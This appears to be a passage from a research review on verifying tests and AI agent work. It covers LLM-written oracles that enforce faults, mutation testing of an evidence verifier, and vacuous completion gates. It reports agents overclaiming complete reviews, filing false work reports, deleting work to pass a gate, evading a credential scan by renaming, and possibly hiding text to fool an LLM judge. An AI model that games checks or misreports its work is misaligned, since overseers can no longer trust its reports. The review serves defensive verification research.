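*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested four models on correct and deliberately faulty versions of code from 24 Java projects. The models mainly produced oracles that described what the code did. Their accuracy fell below 50% in some settings. It rose by up to 15.4% when the tests used developer-written names instead of automatically generated ones, presumably because a good name gives a clue to what the code is for. The study's models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are now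 old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied the consequences in real projects. They took 145 changes that developers had made to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and put small faults into the changed code, one at a time. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. The researchers ran every test on both versions.

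| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the faulty code, passes on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on the faulty code, fails on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The first row contains the tests that reveal the fault. The second contains *fault-enforcing* tests, which treat the fault as correct behaviour and are several times as common. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a normal call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should.

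The usual way of selecting generated tests makes this worse. Most tools keep a test only if it passes on the code they were given. When that code is faulty, they discard every test in the first row, and the remaining tests either miss the fault or enforce it. Of the tests they would keep, those that enforce the fault make up 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

The rule is sensible in one respect, because most failing tests are wrong. Of the 5,389 generated tests that failed on faulty code, 626 had found the fault and the other 4,763 also failed on the correct code. Someone who investigated every failure would face more than seven false alarms for each real one. But a tool that discards every failing test has a false-accept rate of 100% for faults already in the code, however many tests it writes.

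Fault-enforcing tests also tend to survive later changes to the code. Charoosaei and colleagues carried 2,480 fault-test pairs forward through later versions of the projects. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault, and most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests began to detect their fault. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but under 8% in Qiskit and pandas.

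The faults were artificial, and the researchers selected ones that existing tests had missed, so these percentages don't measure how often a generated test will enforce a real bug in ordinary work. They also apply only where nobody reads the tests before accepting them. A stronger model, or one given a written specification, might do better.

### Measuring the strength of an oracle

Coverage doesn't measure whether a test checks the result, so Shi and colleagues also measure *oracle strength*. They change a function's return value, for instance by turning "true" into "false" or adding 1 to a whole number, and rerun the test. A change counts as caught only if one of the test's assertions fails. A crash doesn't count, since it would have happened whatever the test asserted. The score is the share of changes caught, counting only those in parts of the function that the test reaches.

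The language models' tests scored 0.84 on average for returned values, with 0.90 for true-or-false values and 0.71 for collections such as lists. They did much worse on the contents of more complex objects. When the researchers replaced an object with one of the same type filled with default values, the tests caught 53 of 163 changes, or 33%. Many of the tests checked little beyond whether an object was returned. The score for errors was 0.63, partly because some tests accepted any error when the function should raise a particular one.

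Oracle strength measures whether a test detects changes to the code, treating the existing function as correct. A fault-enforcing test can therefore get a perfect score, because it detects every departure from the faulty behaviour. The measure would expose a test with no real assertions, but checking whether the assertions are correct requires a standard other than the code.

The study also found tests that would pass whatever the code did. One of its four methods used Panta, a tool that writes and repairs tests automatically. In 1,073 of 3,580 cases, Panta produced a placeholder that asserted only that "true" is true. Shi and colleagues removed these placeholders before scoring. In an ordinary project they would have appeared as passing tests, so a manager counting passing tests would have included cases where Panta had failed to write a test.

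### Writing the test before seeing the code

An alternative to taking expected values from the code is to have the language model derive them from the requirements. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested this on ten real bugs from a Java library, giving five models a plain-language requirement and no code. The models' oracles agreed more with the requirement than with the program. That is encouraging, but ten bugs is a small sample, and the researchers wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with the corrected code. A requirement written that way describes exactly the behaviour that the bug affects, which an ordinary requirement may leave vague.

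*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compares a program's author with a separate tester when both are language models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services from specifications, and tests for them. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first copy's conversation or tests, wrote its own tests from the specification, then added more after reading the code. When both sets of tests were run five times on 46 deliberate faults, the author's tests caught 85% and the separate tester's caught 95%.

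The faults that made the difference were ones that the author had avoided in its own code but had not tested for. For example, one service had to recognise a repeated payment request from the same user. The author's code did this, but its tests would have passed a version that recognised the repeat only within the same login session. Of the 46 faults, 34 were tied, 11 favoured the separate tester and 1 favoured the author. Sion and April had registered the hypothesis in advance, and the result is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), though it rests on the 12 faults that were not tied.

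GPT-5.5, a tester from another company, caught 85%, no more than the author's own tests. With only one model from each company, this result could reflect GPT-5.5's ability at the task as much as the value of using different models. The author also wrote no faulty programs in these trials, so the trials could not show whether a separate tester avoids copying the author's mistakes, the danger that Charoosaei and colleagues measured.

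However, if the separate tester's tests had been a condition for release, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 trials. This was partly because the researchers' test runner called every test without the inputs that some of them needed, so those tests failed on every program. The fault was discovered because the model that had written the program examined the failures and objected. Even when run properly, the tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs.

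## Deleting the refusals of an evidence verifier one at a time

Hill made mutants of the check, whereas Canedo made mutants of the program under test. Hill's program verifies packages of evidence behind published claims about AI agents. The first version he measured contained 112 statements that could each refuse a package for a stated reason. He disabled these refusals one at a time and reran the tests. In 75 cases, no test failed.

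A package holds result files, headline numbers such as a security score, and a *hash* of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. The verifier checks each file against its hash, recomputes the headline numbers from the files, and compares them with the numbers in the package. If it finds nothing wrong, the package can go into a public registry and its numbers onto a web page.

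An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited the verifier and found that it passed packages with false headline numbers. In the central case, the recomputation ran over an empty file and so found no mismatch. Hill adopted D'Erme's correction, spent a day searching by hand and found four more defects. In three of them, a comparison or calculation skipped a value that was missing or had an unexpected form. The fourth was that no rule required a check to read every file listed as evidence. The specification expressly allowed two of the four defects, so comparing the program with its specification would not have exposed those two.

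Other people's verifiers have had the same kind of defect. Cosign is a tool that signs software containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) and verifies signed statements about them. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-35929 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, versions before 1.10.1 could report success when a container had no statement of the type the user asked for, as long as it had another statement with a valid signature. For example, a check for a list of components could pass because the container had a signed vulnerability report. OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6*, a security advisory from April 2026, described a similar fault in another cosign command, which could print "Verified OK" for a statement that was of the wrong type or that it could not parse. The developers have fixed both faults. Hill notes that in the 2022 fault cosign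 applied its filter to the wrong thing, whereas his own program skipped a comparison. Both verifiers passed even though the thing they were meant to examine was missing.

### How the deletions work

The verifier adds a named reason to a list for each problem it finds, and passes the package if the list is empty at the end. Hill's tool takes each statement that adds a reason in turn, replaces it with an instruction to do nothing, runs the tests, and restores it. The tool counts a deletion as noticed if an ordinary test of the verifier fails, if the verifier starts refusing a known good package, or if it stops refusing any of a set of sample bad packages. The score is the fraction of refusals whose deletion was noticed, leaving out a few that no package can trigger. A run over 143 refusals took under six minutes.

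Most earlier work on grading checks changes the check's input, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do with the documents an agent produces. Hill argues that changing the check itself answers a different question, and cites MASC, a study that planted 20,303 coding mistakes in software to test nine tools that detect cryptography misuse. One tool was analysing only 871 of 2,515 altered Android apps, and the researchers say their planted mistakes did not reveal this. Deleting the tool's refusals might not have revealed it either, since a refusal can be well tested and still never run on most of the files. Bad inputs measure which violations a check catches, while deletions measure how many of its rules have been tested.

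Hill wrote the verifier, the tests and the tool that deletes refusals, and every package in the registry comes from his projects. All his figures are therefore his own measurements of one system.

### Fixing four defects and testing 75 refusals

| State of the verifier | Refusals scored | Deletions noticed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After D'Erme's first correction | 112 | 37 | 33.0% |
| After fixes for the four known defects | 119 | 39 | 32.8% |
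| After a test for each unnoticed refusal | 119 | 112 | 94.1% |
| After further changes to code and tests | 143 | 143 | 100% |

The 75 unnoticed deletions in the first row may include refusals that no package could ever have triggered, which would not have needed tests. Hill did not check each one at the time. By the last row he had a triggering package for every refusal except a handful of lines, but the code had changed by then. He compares his two thirds with IBM's figure of one vacuous formula in five, but the comparison means little because IBM counted properties that passed and he counted refusals without a working test.

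After an audit, engineers usually fix each defect and add a test to keep it from returning. Hill did this for his four defects, with a sample bad package for each, and the verifier now refuses all four kinds. The fixes needed seven new refusals, but the tests detected the deletion of only two of them. Of the original 112 refusals, the tests detected 37 deletions both before and after the fixes. Nobody had looked at most of the others, including a cluster in the code that handles one type of package.

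He cites a similar case reported by Muhammad Bilal and Ali Hassaan Mughal. A form in a rental-search assistant with 1,553 test cases stopped working in the browser. The developers fixed it and added a test, but the test ran without a browser, in the same set-up that had missed the fault, and the fault shipped again.

For the third row, Hill had a test written for each of the 75 unnoticed refusals. Each test compares the verifier's whole list of reasons with the expected list, so a package that fails for some other reason does not count. Six workers wrote the tests at the same time in one shared copy of the code, and at least one saw another altering the verifier during its own trial. Hill therefore ignored the workers' counts and took the score from a single fresh run.

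The jump from 33% to 94% was largely guaranteed, because a test designed to fail when a certain refusal is deleted will raise a score that counts the deletions tests catch. The two interventions also differed in size (75 tests versus four fixes), and Hill did not try putting the same effort into another kind of test. He proposes, but has not run, a fairer trial in which he would announce a second type of alteration in advance (reversed comparisons, shifted limits) and score the existing tests against it.

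The same caution applies to a perfect score in *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of 222 tasks in writing checks for AI agents. Its test suites detected alterations to the reference checks in all 1,410 configurations. But *VerifierBench* kept a task only if its suite detected every alteration, among other conditions, so the score is little evidence of how often an unscreened suite would do so.

### Why 16 bad packages could catch at most 16 deletions

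Hill already had an automatic job whose stated purpose was to prove that the verifier could refuse. The job ran the verifier on 16 sample bad packages and confirmed that the verifier refused each one. On its own, the job detected 10 of the 112 deletions.

However well chosen, 16 samples could reveal at most 16 of the 112 deletions, or 14%, because each sample can reveal at most one. If a sample package breaks one rule and the verifier gives one reason for refusing it, the package passes only when the statement behind that reason is deleted, so the job detects only that deletion. If the package breaks two rules, the job detects neither deletion, because the verifier still refuses the package for the other reason. Six of the samples revealed no deletions.

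This limit comes from checking only whether the verifier refused. A test that compares the full list of reasons would catch both deletions in the two-rule example, because each removes an entry from the list. Hill's ordinary tests already ran the same 16 packages and compared the lists, which is why the job caught none of the 75 deletions that those tests missed.

Another way around the limit is to generate bad examples in bulk. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) describes a checker for a formal language meant for AI agents that do science. The checker has 14 classes of rejection, with a minimal failing program for each, and its developers also ran 541 altered programs through it. They disabled some checks to see what each contributed. Without the checks on one kind of relation and a related scan, the checker accepted 37 programs that it normally rejects, and nothing else changed. An organisation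 can use a result like this to learn which violations a rule is there to stop, as well as whether the rule works.

### A perfect score from tests that were already failing

The first time Hill measured the verifier after fixing the four defects, his tool reported that the tests had detected all 119 deletions.

One of his fixes had introduced the rule that each listed file must be read by at least one check. Two real packages broke this rule, so the verifier correctly refused them, but two existing tests still required them to pass. Those tests were therefore failing before the tool deleted anything. Because the tool took any failing test to mean that a deletion had been detected, it counted all 119 deletions as detected, while a valid run counted 39.

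Hill then added a rule that the tool must stop unless the unmodified verifier passes all its tests. Other mutation tools have long worked this way. PIT, a tool for Java, will not start if any tests fail, and the guide to cargo-mutants, a tool for Rust, tells users to fix failing tests first. This rule is easy to forget in a home-made tool, which will then report a misleadingly good result instead of an error if tests are already failing.

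### How the score moves when the count changes

Hill's repository holds more measurements than the four in the table. In order, the scores were 33.0, 32.8, 94.1, 95.7, 96.0, 95.3, 94.7, 99.2, 100, 97.2 and 100%. The score fell four times, each time because Hill had added refusals faster than tests for them. The number of deletions that the tests detected never fell. For example, support for a new type of package added 12 refusals. The number detected rose from 131 to 139, but the score dropped from 100% to 97.2%.

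He now runs the measurement automatically on each change and rejects any change that scores below 99%. When the limit was 94%, the check rejected a change in which he had added a comparison without a test. That is better evidence for the method than the score's rise to 94%, because nobody had written tests for that code with the score in mind.

The score can also rise when nothing has improved. It rose from 94.1% to 95.7% because the number of refusals scored fell from 119 to 117, while the number of deletions detected stayed at 112. Hill demonstrated a worse case by moving four refusals into one shared piece of code. The verifier behaved as before, but the tool now counted 140 refusals instead of 143. Deleting the shared statement disables all four refusals, so a test of any one of them detects the deletion, and the score no longer depends on testing the other three.

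To prevent this, the tool now has a declared number of refusals and stops if it finds a different number. Such a rule is an *existence requirement*, meaning that the things to be checked must be present in the expected number before anyone judges anything else about them.

A check that judges live systems needs the same condition. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a gate that decided whether a new version of some monitoring software could be released. One part was supposed to confirm, in two cases, that a detector stayed silent when it should, but neither case ran because nobody had set up a database they needed. Another part ran six of its eight cases. Both parts looked for violations only among the cases that had produced a result, found none and passed. This went on for about two weeks, and the only outward sign was that the gate finished in 48 seconds, which looked like good performance.

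Jeon changed the gate to calculate the expected number of cases from the case definitions and to fail if fewer run. On the next run, the gate failed with the same six of eight cases that it had previously passed. Of 11 tests written for the new rule, six failed on the old code. Jeon advises trying every gate on an input where nothing works, because a rule that counts violations will pass an empty set, and inputs where everything works will never reveal that. The system is private and the account is Jeon's own, so it adds a second example of the fault but no estimate of how common it is.

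### Refusals that nobody wrote

The tool independently pointed to the right place for three of the four defects Hill had found by hand. Each of the three kept the verifier from reaching some refusal, and the tests had still passed when the tool deleted a refusal of that kind. The tool did not detect the fourth defect, the missing rule about unread files, because it can only delete statements that exist.

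A score of 100% has the same gap. After the verifier reached it, D'Erme reported that the verifier would accept evidence stored outside the package, where a reader on another computer might not have it. He also found that nothing checked certain declared accuracy figures against the results behind them. In the package that Hill used as his known good example, one set of figures was higher than its results implied, but the verifier still passed the package because no refusal covered the discrepancy. The tool also leaves out six refusals that the program expresses in another form, such as stopping early with an error.

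A mathematical proof, like a test, covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) altered the code of programs that came with a machine-checked proof of correctness, including three that check the answers of automated solvers. An alteration counted as caught if the proof then failed, and 396 of 492 were caught. Of the 96 that were not, 32 made a program refuse more than it should. The proofs still passed because they guaranteed only that the checker would not accept a wrong answer, which left it free to reject right ones. Another five were in the code that prints the verdict, which the proof did not cover, so a proven checker could have reached the right result and printed the wrong one. The researchers then extended the proof to that code. An AI agent sorted the uncaught alterations into these groups, and the researchers tested only some of them against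 a reference program, so the count for each group is less certain than the total.

Whether a refusal is worth having is a separate question. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) requires a check's failures to separate products that work for users from those that don't before the check may block a release. A check can detect exactly what it is named for and still not meet this requirement, if what it detects is unrelated to whether the product works.

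### Reports that no check reads

When Hill first applied the rule about unread files to his registry, the verifier refused packages from three of his five projects. Four kinds of file had hashes, so nobody could change them unnoticed, but no check had compared their contents with anything. Two were text summaries, one stated how many planted defects an agent had fixed, and one reported how much results varied between runs. Hill says the claims in them were true, but the verifier had not established that.

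This led Hill to suggest that files produced as reports are bound less tightly to the evidence than files that another check takes as input. A value is *bound* to the evidence if a check fails when the value is wrong. He suggests this is because authors bind the files that a check reads but treat the ones for human readers as disposable, although people act on them. In the payment example, the nightly program reads the payment records, while managers may read only a monthly summary that no program compares with the records.

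The four kinds of unchecked file in Hill's data all serve as reports. The problem isn't limited to human-readable files, because the report on variation was in a machine-readable format and no check had read it either. With only four kinds of file, all from one author, this pattern needs testing elsewhere. Nobody has yet run the test Hill proposes, which is to sample security reports, evaluation write-ups and similar documents from other organisations, and to fix the rules for classifying them before looking at the results.

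He fixed the verifier by making it compare each report's headline with the recomputed values and refuse any report it could not read. All three projects passed on 16 August. By 18 August, one of them had issued a new package with unread evidence files, and the verifier refused that package.

A check can also satisfy the rule by opening a file without using most of what is in it. Hill took 11 references from checks to evidence files, changed a value in each file and updated its hash. The verifier still passed four of the altered packages. The values were minor, such as a format version and a count in a narrative passage, but a reader could reasonably have assumed the verifier checked them.

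### Seven measurements of nothing

Hill records seven occasions when his own tools reported a plausible result without measuring what he meant to measure.

| What he was doing | What went wrong | What he saw |
|---|---|---|
| Running the 16 bad packages | The verifier never started | 16 refusals |
| Running them again months later | The command had a wrong path | 16 refusals |
| Testing an altered package | The alteration failed, so the verifier read the original | A pass, as if he had found a defect |
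| Confirming a fifth defect | He was using an old copy of the code | A defect that the current code did not have |
| Deleting refusals after the four fixes | The tests were already failing | 119 of 119 noticed |
| Updating the numbers in his paper | The search-and-replace found no match | A new copy of the paper with the old numbers |
| Adding other projects' packages to the automatic tests | The settings pointed to folders that did not exist, so six tests did not run | A successful run with an unchanged score |

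Four of the seven errors occurred in tools that he had built to find checks of exactly this kind, so knowing about the problem was not much protection. Two of the seven made the verifier look worse than it was, by suggesting defects that were not there.

Hill draws three working rules from the list. The first is to run a known case beside every measurement, as he did the second time he ran the 16 bad packages. The second is to recheck, after any fix, whatever he had ruled out earlier, because an outdated exclusion looks the same as a valid one. The third is to prefer operations that stop with an error when they have nothing to do. He replaced his search-and-replace with an editor that gives an error if the text is missing. He also plans to make automatic tests fail instead of being skipped when they cannot find their packages, but he had not done this when he wrote the paper.

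Someone then found another case after copying the project onto a Windows computer. The default settings there change the invisible characters that end each line of text, so the hashes no longer matched. The verifier still refused all the sample bad packages, which now numbered 20, so a count of refusals would have looked perfect. But for 14 of them, the reason the sample was meant to demonstrate had disappeared from the list, and only the mismatched hashes remained. The known good package failed too.

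## Completion checks in a catalogue of 69 AI agent tasks

Many systems that run AI agents treat a task as finished when the agent says so. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead wrote a separate check, which they call a *gate*, for each of 69 tasks, such as repairing a set of accounts or completing a data-protection agreement. The gates had already passed review and reached users when the researchers tested them on deliberately damaged work, and many of the gates accepted it.

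Varun Bhardwaj designed the study and founded the company that develops the software it measured. The same project produced the tasks, the gates and most of the defects. The code is public, so others can repeat most of the measurements, but the error rates apply only to these gates.

### Why an agent's "done" is not a check

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on twelve models to review every file in a collection of documents or code. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 409 of those runs it claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the skipped files.

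A user who accepts every review that comes without an admission of incompleteness will accept 622 of the 774 incomplete reviews, a false-accept rate α of 80%. The lack of an admission is also poor evidence that a review is complete, since at least 63% of the reviews without one were incomplete, compared with 68% of all reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

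Reports that admit failure are more reliable than reports that claim completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build or improve other agents, the work records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports from real programming sessions.

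An agent can make a false report without intending to mislead. In one trial by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent saved its file outside the folder that the gate examined and reported "Created and verified". The gate found the folder unchanged and rejected the work. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in simulated environments, where some agents reached the goal but failed to stop and report it.

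A gate checks the work itself, not the agent's account of it. The system stops the run if the agent alters any of the gate's files. Most of the gates (44) are small programs written for a single task, while others compare a document with a required format or run a suite of tests. None uses a language model, so the requirement that a text be readable, for example, becomes an average of at most 25 words per sentence. This is a crude substitute, since short sentences can be nonsense, but anyone can see what the gate computes.

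### Gates that pass when the work is missing

A gate is *vacuous* if its condition holds when the agent's work is absent or empty. The name comes from IBM's work on hardware verification.

An agent can therefore pass a vacuous gate by deleting its work. The agent is allowed to change its own files, so it can delete them. The gate then evaluates P(∅), which is true, and passes. The system records the task as done after one attempt, in a record that looks the same as one for a real success. The proof shows that such an agent is possible, but not how often agents behave this way.

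One task gave the agent a ledger that did not balance. The gate checked that total debits equalled total credits and that every transaction had a category. Deleting every transaction satisfied both conditions, because both totals were then zero and no transaction lacked a category. The instructions forbade deleting transactions, but the gate did not check for deletions. Organisations use gates because they cannot rely on agents to obey instructions, yet this rule still depended on the agent's obedience.

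In another task, the gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. A citation names a *reporter*, a series of volumes that publishes court decisions. The gate searched the document for citations that used the reporter abbreviations listed in a reference file, then compared each one it found with that file. When the researchers inserted the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", the gate passed the document because the file lacked the abbreviation "F.3d" and the search never found the citation. An invented citation may well name a reporter that the file lacks, and the gate would miss every such citation.

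Each condition in the two gates is correct on its own. Debits should equal credits, every transaction should have a category, and every citation found should be genuine. But a statement about every item in a collection is true when the collection is empty, because there is no item for which it is false. A reviewer therefore has to ask where the items come from and whether there could be none. In the ledger task the agent could empty the collection, and in the citation task the gate's own search left it empty.

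This mistake takes two forms. A test may go through a list and check each item, so it checks nothing when the list is empty. Or it may collect the violations and then check that there are none. The nightly payment program has the second form, which is harder to spot because the final check always runs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues searched their own 2,811 test functions and found 14 with this fault. To confirm the fault, they stopped the software from loading any of the tools it offers to agents. Three security tests still passed, including one meant to check that no tool accepts a file path. One of the 14 tests was only hours old, written by someone who had spent the day repairing the same fault in the gates. The researchers' first search program detected only one of the fault's two forms.

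### Requiring the work to be there

The repair is to require that the items being checked still exist. For the ledger, a rule against empty files would stop an agent from deleting every transaction but not from deleting only the awkward ones. The repaired gate therefore keeps a list of the original transaction identifiers and rejects the ledger if any are missing.

An existence requirement can also reject correct work. Suppose the original ledger contains the same payment twice by mistake. The right repair is to delete one copy, but a gate that requires every original identifier would reject the repaired ledger. Someone has to decide how much the output must contain, and setting that minimum too high raises the false-reject rate β.

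The citation gate shows how hard that decision can be. Requiring at least one recognised citation doesn't help, because a document can contain both real and invented citations. Rejecting every citation to an unlisted reporter would also block genuine citations whenever the list was incomplete. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their reference lists as a minimum, and say a gate should reject only what it can positively contradict. Under that policy, an invented case in an unlisted reporter could still pass unless the gate sends unknown reporters to a person or checks a fuller source.

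The people who write gates may notice false accepts sooner than false rejects. Before the large test, the researchers found six faults by hand and compared each with the gate's documentation. Three of the four false accepts were documented, but neither of the two false rejects was. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. Gate writers may document what they decide not to catch, but they usually haven't imagined the sound work that their gates reject.

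A completion check should also require evidence that the agent did some work. In one case, a missing setting kept an agent program from doing anything, but the log recorded four failed attempts by the agent. The gate correctly rejected the unchanged files, but the logged reason for the failure was wrong.

Checking only that an output exists is not enough. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks for other agents, scores a task zero if its check confirms only that an output exists or has the right form. Established benchmarks have also given credit when no work was done. *VerifierBench* excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. It also found that SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, could give full marks when no tests were counted, so a run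 that did nothing passed.

*Veritas* (2026), a tool for building and testing checks on agents' work, found tasks where a correct run and an idle one left the database in the same state, and the official check could not distinguish them. Requiring a change in the database would not help, because a correct run makes none. The check has to examine something else, such as what the agent told the customer.

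*ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research skills, tests its grader on two bad submissions before using a task. An empty submission should score near zero, and one that looks complete but contains false content should score clearly below real attempts. An organisation could easily run both tests on a compliance check to see whether it detects missing work and false content.

### Values supplied by the party being checked

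A check takes a value f(s) from its subject s and applies a criterion Q to it. The check is *self-attested* if the subject can set f(s) whether or not it has the property that Q is meant to test. A subject without the property can then supply a value that Q accepts and pass the check despite the violation, even when nothing is missing. An anchored expectation, as in Canedo's air traffic simulator, instead distorts the standard against which the value is compared.

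Bhardwaj and colleagues' system recorded which gate had approved each piece of work. According to its documentation, the gate could not supply this information itself, but the program read it from the gate, so a gate could enter another gate's name. The log used hashes to reveal later edits, but these would not have detected a name that was false when it was recorded.

Requiring the name to be present would not have fixed the check, because a false name would also pass. The system itself started the gate, so the researchers made it record which one it had started. The same reasoning applies if the person who makes a payment also types in the name of the second approver. Requiring that field to be filled achieves little, so the check needs evidence that the payer does not control, such as a record of the approver's own login.

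Two commercial AI agents found this fault and two other self-attested checks while auditing the software, and the researchers reproduced the findings by hand. Three examples show that the problem occurs, but not how often. The gate tests could not have found these faults because the tests altered only the agents' work, and the faults were in the software around it.

### Making defects without looking at the gate

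Bhardwaj and colleagues produced their defects without consulting the gates, so that the tests would not be limited to faults that the people who wrote the gates had thought of. They labelled each altered version as defective or sound before any gate ran.

In the *mechanical tier*, a program took finished work that the gate had accepted and emptied a file, filled it with blanks or replaced its contents with filler text. This produced 171 defective versions across 57 tasks. The program also made 62 harmless changes to measure false rejects. An automatic test checked the program's source code and rejected it if it could load a gate, read a gate's code, treat a named task differently or start another program. However, the same team had written the gates and chosen the alterations, so their knowledge of the gates could still have influenced their choices.

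In the *semantic tier*, five AI agents saw the purpose of a task and the finished work, but not the gate. The researchers asked them for changes that would satisfy the wording of the requirement but defeat its purpose. The agents wrote 38 defects for 10 tasks. One kept the required heading in a confidentiality agreement but negated the obligation beneath it. Another renamed "password" to "passwd" to escape a search for exposed credentials. In three unrelated tasks, agents deleted the offending item instead of repairing it. This is the same behaviour as in the proof about vacuous gates, although here the researchers had asked for evasion.

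These 38 defects exposed 16 faults in the gates. Four of the faults were in a task that required every program module to have its own test. The mechanical tier could not cover that task because it altered one file at a time, and the requirement concerned the relation between two files.

One of the labels was wrong. An agent had changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled this a mismatch with the order. The gate correctly passed the invoice, because the numbers are equal. If the researchers had trusted the label, they would have changed a sound gate so that it rejected correct invoices.

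### What the 47 defects were

The project's test suite records 47 gate defects found in this work:

| What the gate did | Defects |
|---|---|
| Accepted defective work | 20 |
| Rejected sound work | 2 |
| Still accepted defective work after a partial repair | 14 |
| Reported a rejection as an inability to check | 11 |

The paper calls all 47 defects vacuous, but its own breakdown contradicts this. In the two false rejects, the gate rejected good work, and in the last group it found something wrong but reported it in the wrong way. In the remaining 34, a gate accepted bad work. The total also doesn't mean that 47 of the 69 gates were faulty, because the 14 partial repairs may concern gates already counted among the 20.

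The measuring tool had a similar fault. It could find only gates that were programs written for a specific task. It returned nothing for the 24 tasks with other kinds of gate, and counted them neither as errors nor as exclusions. The safeguard against unexplained exclusions used the same method to find gates, so it missed the same tasks.

Repairing the tool raised the number of tasks measured from 34 to 57. That left 12 of the 69 unmeasured, though the paper gives reasons for leaving out only 11. The 23 tasks recovered included the ledger task, whose gate had accepted an empty ledger through three releases of the software.

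The repaired tool then returned no verdict on 84 of the 233 mechanical versions, more than a third. In each case the agent's file was empty or malformed, and the gate reported INCAPACITY, meaning that it could not judge the work, when it should have reported REJECT. The tool excluded these cases from the false-accept rate, which made the rate look perfect.

### From 0 of 209 to 14 of 60

After the repairs, the gates rejected all 209 defects from the two tiers. When there are no false accepts in n trials, the researchers calculate the 95% upper limit on α as 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 1.8% for n = 209. The gates also passed all 62 harmless versions, so they were not rejecting everything.

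But the researchers had used these defects to find the faults they then repaired. To see what the set had missed, they left the gates unchanged and made a new kind of defect that kept the structure of the work but removed its content. Documents kept their headings with no text beneath them, data files kept their field names with empty values, and programs kept functions that did nothing.

| | Defects used for the repairs | New kind of defect |
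|---|---|---|
| Defective versions accepted | 0 of 209 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
| 95% interval for α | 0 to 1.8% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Sound versions rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

The two results are compatible because they measure α for different classes of defect. The zero shows that the first set had become *saturated*, meaning that it could reveal nothing more about these gates. Emptying another thousand files would have moved the upper limit closer to zero, but the gates would still have accepted hollow documents.

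The 23.3% covers only hollow work, and nobody measured how often agents deliver that, so it is not the gates' true error rate either. Pooling the two sets gives 14 out of 269, or 5.2%, but this figure depends on how many defects of each kind the researchers generated. Estimating an overall α for ordinary use would require a sample of the defects that agents actually produce. The comparison does show that gates can score perfectly on the defects used for repair and still have a serious weakness elsewhere.

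Three of the 14 involved a weakness that the researchers had already repaired in one gate but not in others. That gate had accepted an operating manual with all its headings and no instructions. The gates for privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements had the same weakness. Emptying a whole file had not revealed it, because this also removed the headings, which the gates checked for. The new defects left the headings in place, so a data-processing agreement without any terms passed.

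The gates first appeared to accept 21 of the 67 new defects, or 31%. In seven of those 21 cases, the altered work still met its requirement, so the researchers dropped them. One task, for example, required that no test contain a fixed pause, and emptying the tests removed the pauses. Because the researchers reviewed only the accepted cases, dropping any of them could only lower the measured rate.

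The researchers recorded the result before repairing anything. Once an organisation repairs its checks against a new set of defects, that set becomes saturated too, and the next measurement needs a different kind of defect.

### Adding a language model as a judge

Some requirements are hard to reduce to a fixed calculation, and an organisation may want a language model to judge the work as well. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove what happens if the work must pass both the fixed gate and the model:

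α(both) ≤ α(fixed gate) and β(both) ≥ β(fixed gate)

Work passes only if both the fixed gate and the model accept it, so adding the model can reduce false accepts but may increase false rejects. Suppose a model were added to the gates that accepted 14 of the 60 hollow versions. If it rejected eight of those 14, the false-accept rate α would fall from 23.3% to 10%. If it also rejected seven of the 35 sound versions, the false-reject rate β would rise from zero to 20%.

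The theorem assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. Even a model that approves everything leaves α unchanged. An agent might hide text in its work to trick the model into approving it, but the work would still have to pass the fixed gate. Both approvals must be required, because if either were enough, a tricked model could pass work that the fixed gate had rejected, and α could rise. The software therefore only allows gates to be combined so that every gate must approve.

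The guarantee covers a single submission, not a process with retries. If an agent's first attempt is sound, the fixed gate alone would accept it and the task would end. But if the model wrongly rejects that attempt, the agent tries again and may damage the work in a way that neither the gate nor the model detects. The organisation then receives defective work that it would not have received without the model. To learn whether a judge helps in such a process, an organisation has to measure how often the work it finally accepts is defective.

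## Auditors who read AI agents' reports in a six-step supply chain

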